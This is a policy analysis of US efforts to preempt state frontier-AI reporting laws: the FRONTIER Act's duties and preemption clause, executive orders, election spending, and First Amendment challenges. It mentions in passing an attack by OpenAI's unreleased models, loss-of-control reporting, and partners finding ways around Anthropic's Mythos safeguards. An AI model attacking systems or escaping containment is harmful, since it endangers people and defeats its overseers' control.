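Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). After seven weeks of comments, they had narrowed the preemption but removed its three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that removing the limit would restrict states permanently.

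The proposed federal duties became stricter. Under the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the states let each company set its own. The main duties would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They would have to report incidents within 72 hours, undergo annual audits and send the department summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The largest companies would also need a licensed organization to assess their safeguards at least twice a year. The department could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

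The preemption clause, Section 9(b), would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers manage that risk, or incident reporting. The word "new" may weaken the clause, because California could argue that SB 53 predates the federal act and so imposes no new obligations. But the ban on enforcement suggests that the clause covers existing laws too, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office identifies SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

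Four savings clauses protect other state powers. States could still:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers
- regulate the companies and people who deploy or use AI, without imposing duties on how developers build, test or release models
- protect minors from harm caused by AI
- set rules for state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

Some state laws would also fall outside the three preempted areas even though the savings clauses do not mention them. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive, because it concerns how a company treats its employees. A state law that prohibited the release of an unreasonably dangerous model might survive too, because it would require no disclosure, audit or incident report. A developer could still argue in court that the law conflicted with the federal scheme. The June draft would have blocked a ban on developing such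 a model, at least for three years.

The bill would leave some gaps in reporting. Preemption would begin on enactment, because the bill sets no later date, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. States also could not require catastrophic-risk disclosures from companies too small for the federal duties. The department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them as training became more efficient.

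A court might also strike down the federal duties but leave preemption in place. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill has no severability clause, which would specify what happens to the rest of the law if a court strikes down part of it. Courts usually remove only the invalid part. If a developer persuaded a court that mandatory risk reports violate the First Amendment, as Andreessen Horowitz's Matt Perault has argued, states might still be unable to impose their own audits or incident reports.

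The FRONTIER Act does not list AI research automation among the subjects that developers must cover in their frameworks, release reports or internal-use summaries. Developers would have to address it only to the extent that it created a catastrophic risk, and would not have to provide figures on how much research they had automated. Obernolte's office lists no such duty in its summary of the June draft either. Section 9, which covers disclosures about a model's capabilities or training that relate to catastrophic risk, might bar a state from collecting the figures. The state could answer that the share of computing power a company gives to autonomous research is a fact about the company, not a model.

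Supporters of disclosure generally preferred the July bill to the June draft. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and welcomed its narrower preemption. After the July attack by OpenAI's unreleased models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, sought a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described passage before the November election as a remote possibility, and Congress did not pass the bill by then.

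### Trahan's move to floor preemption

On November 19, after the election, Trahan revised the proposal to use floor preemption, so stricter state rules would survive. If the revision kept the July bill's 72-hour reporting deadline, that deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but states could still require faster reports. The change addresses the main objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation. It also removes much of what the industry stood to gain, because companies would again have to follow the strictest state's rules as well as federal ones.

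Suppose a state requires large developers to report any loss of control of a model within 24 hours, even if the model is used only in-house, no one has been hurt, and there is no imminent danger. Violations are punished with civil fines. The proposals in Congress would treat this law very differently from one another.

| Proposal | The state's 24-hour rule | Federal duty to report |
|---|---|---|
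| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | None |
| Cruz's Senate version, June 2025 | Suspended only if the state takes the new broadband money | None |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 2025 | The same, for five years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Preempted as regulation of AI development | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Preempted once a federal framework exists | For deployed models, so possibly none here |
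| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Probably blocked for three years | Within 15 days, if the event meets the federal definition |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Preempted with no end date | Within 72 hours |
| Floor preemption, November 2026 | Stays in force | Within 72 hours, if the July duty is unchanged |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the state would lose two days of warning but keep access to the report, since its attorney general could ask to receive federal filings and sue a developer that failed to submit one. That is a modest loss compared with the moratorium, under which no government would have been entitled to hear about the incident. The harder problem would arise if the federal rule later proved inadequate, because the state could not strengthen its own rule unless the federal law had floor preemption or an expiration date.

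### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Opponents of state regulation also tried to influence which legislators would vote on these bills. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the end of the year it had raised $125 million, including commitments. The group supports candidates of both parties and wants a single national AI policy.

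Its first public target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The group announced a multimillion-dollar campaign against him in November 2025. Some of its advertisements criticized him for his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than for his AI bill. Bores used the attacks to raise money and to present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared.

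The campaign could not undo the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had signed in its final form three months before the June 2026 primary. It made more sense as a warning to other legislators, but there is little sign that it worked in Illinois, where the House unanimously passed a stricter bill. It may have worked better on members of Congress, who face more expensive races, though decisions not to sponsor a bill are hard to observe.

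Supporters of regulation also spent money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Carson, a critic of the federal bills, helps lead both that group and Americans for Responsible Innovation, so he has a stake in the elections.

Democrats won the November midterms and are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. The result makes preemption without federal duties much less likely, though it was not simply a defeat for Leading the Future, which had backed Democrats as well as Republicans. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress unless it passes first. Democrats will then decide which bills reach a vote, but they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Trump wants one federal standard in place of state rules, while Trahan's latest version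 would let states exceed it. A continued stalemate favors the states, because the New York law and most of the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027.

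## Executive action against state AI laws

The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress by joining lawsuits, threatening states' federal grants and asking agencies to claim authority over AI. So far, none of this has stopped a state from enforcing a frontier reporting mandate. Meanwhile, the administration has begun asking frontier developers to volunteer their models for government testing.

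### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, the same month the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill. Sacks was one of its three signatories. Its section on removing red tape calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," whether state or federal.

The plan recommended that the federal government withhold AI-related funding from states with burdensome AI rules, but it did not propose to preempt state laws. States would remain free to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The White House budget office would ensure that agencies considered a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary grants. The plan did not define a burdensome law, so a state could not tell whether a reporting mandate would cost it funding. The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission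 to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934.

Elsewhere the plan acknowledges the dangers that the state laws address, warning that the most powerful models may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluate frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers," but it does not require developers to take part or to report anything.

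The plan is stricter about biology than about AI companies' accounts of their own safety. It would require institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation."

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (Wilson Center, 2026) found that by late August 2026, agencies had finished a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. The audit cites CAISI's published evaluations of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These evaluations provide no information about the American models that the state laws mainly affect.

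### The order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and sets up five ways to act against state laws until Congress passes such a standard. A president cannot invalidate a state law by executive order, so each of the five relies on a power an agency already has or claims to have.

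| Route | Legal power claimed | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | Federal court claims that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal rules | January 10, 2026 | Formed January 9; no known case against a frontier reporting law | A judge must agree |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | The statute on its telecommunications agency's functions | March 11, 2026 | Apparently unpublished | A listed law stays in force |
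| Commerce conditions on BEAD funds | The broadband program's own statute | March 11, 2026 | Apparently unpublished | Congress did not tie the grants to AI policy |
| FCC proceeding on a federal reporting standard | None named in the order; presumably the Communications Act | 90 days after the Commerce list | Apparently not begun | Doubtful authority over AI models |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | The federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices | March 11, 2026 | Proposal issued in July | Reporting laws do not make models deceive anyone |

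The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. An FTC spokesman had promised in April that the agency's statement would come "very soon." Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) attributed some of the delay to the difficulty of writing novel policies that would survive in court.

The missing Commerce list matters most, because the BEAD conditions and the FCC proceeding both depend on it. The department had not published it by June. In its August audit, the Wilson Center credited the order with creating a process for identifying state laws but did not mention a finished list, and the list apparently had not appeared by early December. One possible reason is that Commerce would have to decide whether to name Republican-led states such as Texas, which has its own AI law.

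### SB 53 in the draft and the final order

A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 by name. The final version names only a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, but its wording still covers frontier reporting. The Commerce Department must list, at a minimum, any law that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution. An official who thinks SB 53 violates the First Amendment would have to list it.

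Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, both Republicans, wanted New York's RAISE Act considered too. In February 2026, they wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it and Colorado's act, according to *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). But the law firm Baker Botts points out in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that a developer would have to keep complying with a listed law until a court blocked it, which could take months or years.

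### Grants and private pressure

The BEAD condition would apply only to "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants if they are clear and related to the program's purpose, but an agency can add only those that the statute allows. The order seems designed to address this problem. It directs Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI laws undermines broadband projects, and it limits the cutoff to what federal law permits. Still, a safety report filed with California seems unlikely to interfere with laying cable. A state could also point out that the Senate had just refused to tie broadband money to AI laws.

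The order also requires agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants other than broadband funding from states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states sign a binding agreement not to enforce the laws while the grant lasts. The threat can influence legislators even if no agency carries it out, but the governors of New York and Illinois still signed their final frontier AI laws after the order.

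White House officials have also intervened privately in Republican states to change AI bills they dislike, an effort Axios compared to whack-a-mole. Private pressure requires no legal authority and may have achieved more than formal measures. It is less useful against the three frontier mandates, because Democrats control the legislatures that passed them.

### The Colorado lawsuit and the FTC proposal

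Colorado's AI Act required companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent those systems from discriminating on grounds such as race or sex. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026. The company argued that the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated equal protection, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

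The federal government joined the case two weeks later, but only on the equal protection claim. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintended disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government the right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as publicly important. That right would be of little use against SB 53, which distinguishes between companies by size rather than between people by race or sex.

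The court has not ruled on any of these claims. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce the act until two weeks after a decision on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, and that the court's order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. The legislature replaced the act in May 2026. xAI does not have to file its request until 28 days after the state finishes writing the rules, and the docket showed no request in mid-November. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure for a new law, but Colorado had postponed the original act before xAI sued.

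Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's July 2026 proposal also mentions Colorado's original act, which the state had already repealed. Under the order's theory, a state cannot require a model to alter truthful answers, because the developer would then be deceiving consumers in violation of federal law. Whatever its merits against a discrimination law, this theory does not apply to SB 53, which doesn't regulate a model's answers. SB 53 itself forbids developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

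In August, the Justice Department sided with xAI in another case by filing a statement supporting the company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on software that creates fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). But neither the department nor any developer appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The companies these laws cover may see little to gain from suing, since some have asked for federal versions of the same duties.

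### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is the most serious legal threat to reporting mandates. When a government makes a company publish something, it regulates the company's speech, and the outcome often depends on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them as follows:

- *Zauderer* review, the most lenient, allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech if they are reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome.
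- The *Central Hudson* test also applies to commercial speech, but the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny applies to most other laws that dictate what someone says. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

Courts are testing these rules on another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, and Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block it in March 2026. Reason (2026) reported that he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help the public decide whether to use a model. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient one, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

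xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, and filed its opening brief in May, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It wants *Zauderer* limited to disclosures that prevent consumer deception, or to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this would call many proposed AI transparency requirements into question.

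The precedent most helpful to SB 53's opponents is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked that requirement because it made companies address politically contested topics. But the judges suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing policies.

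Parts of SB 53 resemble the policies that the judges would have allowed. A developer writes its own safety framework, and the state does not tell it what conclusion to reach. Requirements to state basic facts in a release report, or to report a theft of model weights that led to an injury, should be even easier to defend. The risk assessments are more vulnerable because a company has to discuss catastrophic risk as the state defines it, even if its managers consider the danger speculative. Risk assessments also necessarily contain judgments, and Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead.

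The summaries of risks from internal use are even further from ordinary commercial speech, because no customer can buy the model. California could reply that these summaries go to the state in confidence, so the company is not speaking to the public, but that may not be enough. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online services assess risks to children, even though those reports also went to the state in confidence.

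If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest. The parties would dispute whether California could achieve as much with a narrower law. Opponents could also cite decisions that struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the danger. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's unreleased models makes it harder to call loss of control speculative, though nobody has documented a catastrophe on the scale the statute describes.

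A victory on compelled-speech grounds would also hurt supporters of a federal standard, because the First Amendment binds Congress and the FCC too. If a court held that no government could require published risk assessments, similar provisions in the FRONTIER Act would also fail. The compelled-speech argument is therefore an objection to reporting mandates in general, whereas most of the order's other arguments concern only state power.

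### Interstate commerce and the FCC

Trump's order also alleges that some state laws regulate beyond state borders. Courts have long held that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Institute for Law & AI reads the order as suggesting that the Justice Department will sue on this basis.

The Supreme Court made such suits harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs born to sows kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The justices rejected the idea that a law is invalid simply because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. Challengers can still argue that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, but the justices disagreed about how courts should make that comparison.

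SB 53 looks less vulnerable to a legal challenge than the pork law. It applies equally to companies inside and outside California, many of the developers it covers are based there, and it doesn't tell any company how to build a model. Opponents would need evidence that it imposes a heavy burden, which they still lack. They might do better against Illinois's law because it requires annual audits.

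The order also mentions state laws that conflict with existing federal regulations, but no federal regulation currently governs reporting by frontier AI developers. The closest was the Biden-era rule on quarterly reports, which never took effect.

An FCC standard could fill that gap, but it would also be a reporting mandate, though perhaps a lighter one than SB 53. The Communications Act gives the commission authority over communications services such as telephone networks. A chatbot uses the internet but is not a communications network, and training a model inside a company's data center is even further from the commission's usual work. Twenty-three state attorneys general have told the FCC that it has no authority to preempt state AI laws.

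Opponents of preemption by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) have a strong case. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not broadly override state internet rules in an area where it had said it lacked the power to regulate. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. The FCC would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models, and the Communications Act of 1934 is unlikely to support that claim.

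### The turn toward voluntary testing

In June 2026 the administration became more involved in overseeing frontier models through Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to have the government assess their models' cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, so the order creates no reporting mandate. It builds on the Action Plan's proposal for testing in partnership with companies.

According to the Wilson Center, the administration also used compulsory powers that month to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos system after the company's partners flagged ways around its safeguards. This went further than SB 53, which gives California no power to restrict access to a model. The administration therefore does not object to all government intervention in frontier AI, but it has so far preferred to act case by case rather than require regular reports.

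In September Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents. In October the White House announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under intelligence director Jay Clayton. The group formally adopted its charter that month, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It must reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions." The task force has a 120-day deadline for its report, which should therefore come in early 2027, after the New York law and most of the Illinois law have taken effect. The deadline imposes no duty on developers. The report could recommend a federal reporting mandate, but the task force cannot create one by itself.

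The Justice Department has since merged the unit that challenges state laws into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which also directs prosecutions of AI crimes and works with Clayton's group. The department did not disclose the task force's staffing or budget (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). Trump's 2025 order had made challenging state laws the unit's "sole responsibility," so the merger could leave less time for those cases.

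On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. A senior official encouraged companies to limit what AI agents can do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. The announcement does not mention a duty to report to the government. It may still give companies a reason to keep good safety records, because prosecutors will look at their compliance programs if something goes wrong.

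If a large developer discovers that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks, Executive Order 14409 allows it to offer the model to the government for assessment or keep the discovery to itself. SB 53 requires the developer to send California a summary if its own assessment finds a catastrophic risk from using the model internally.
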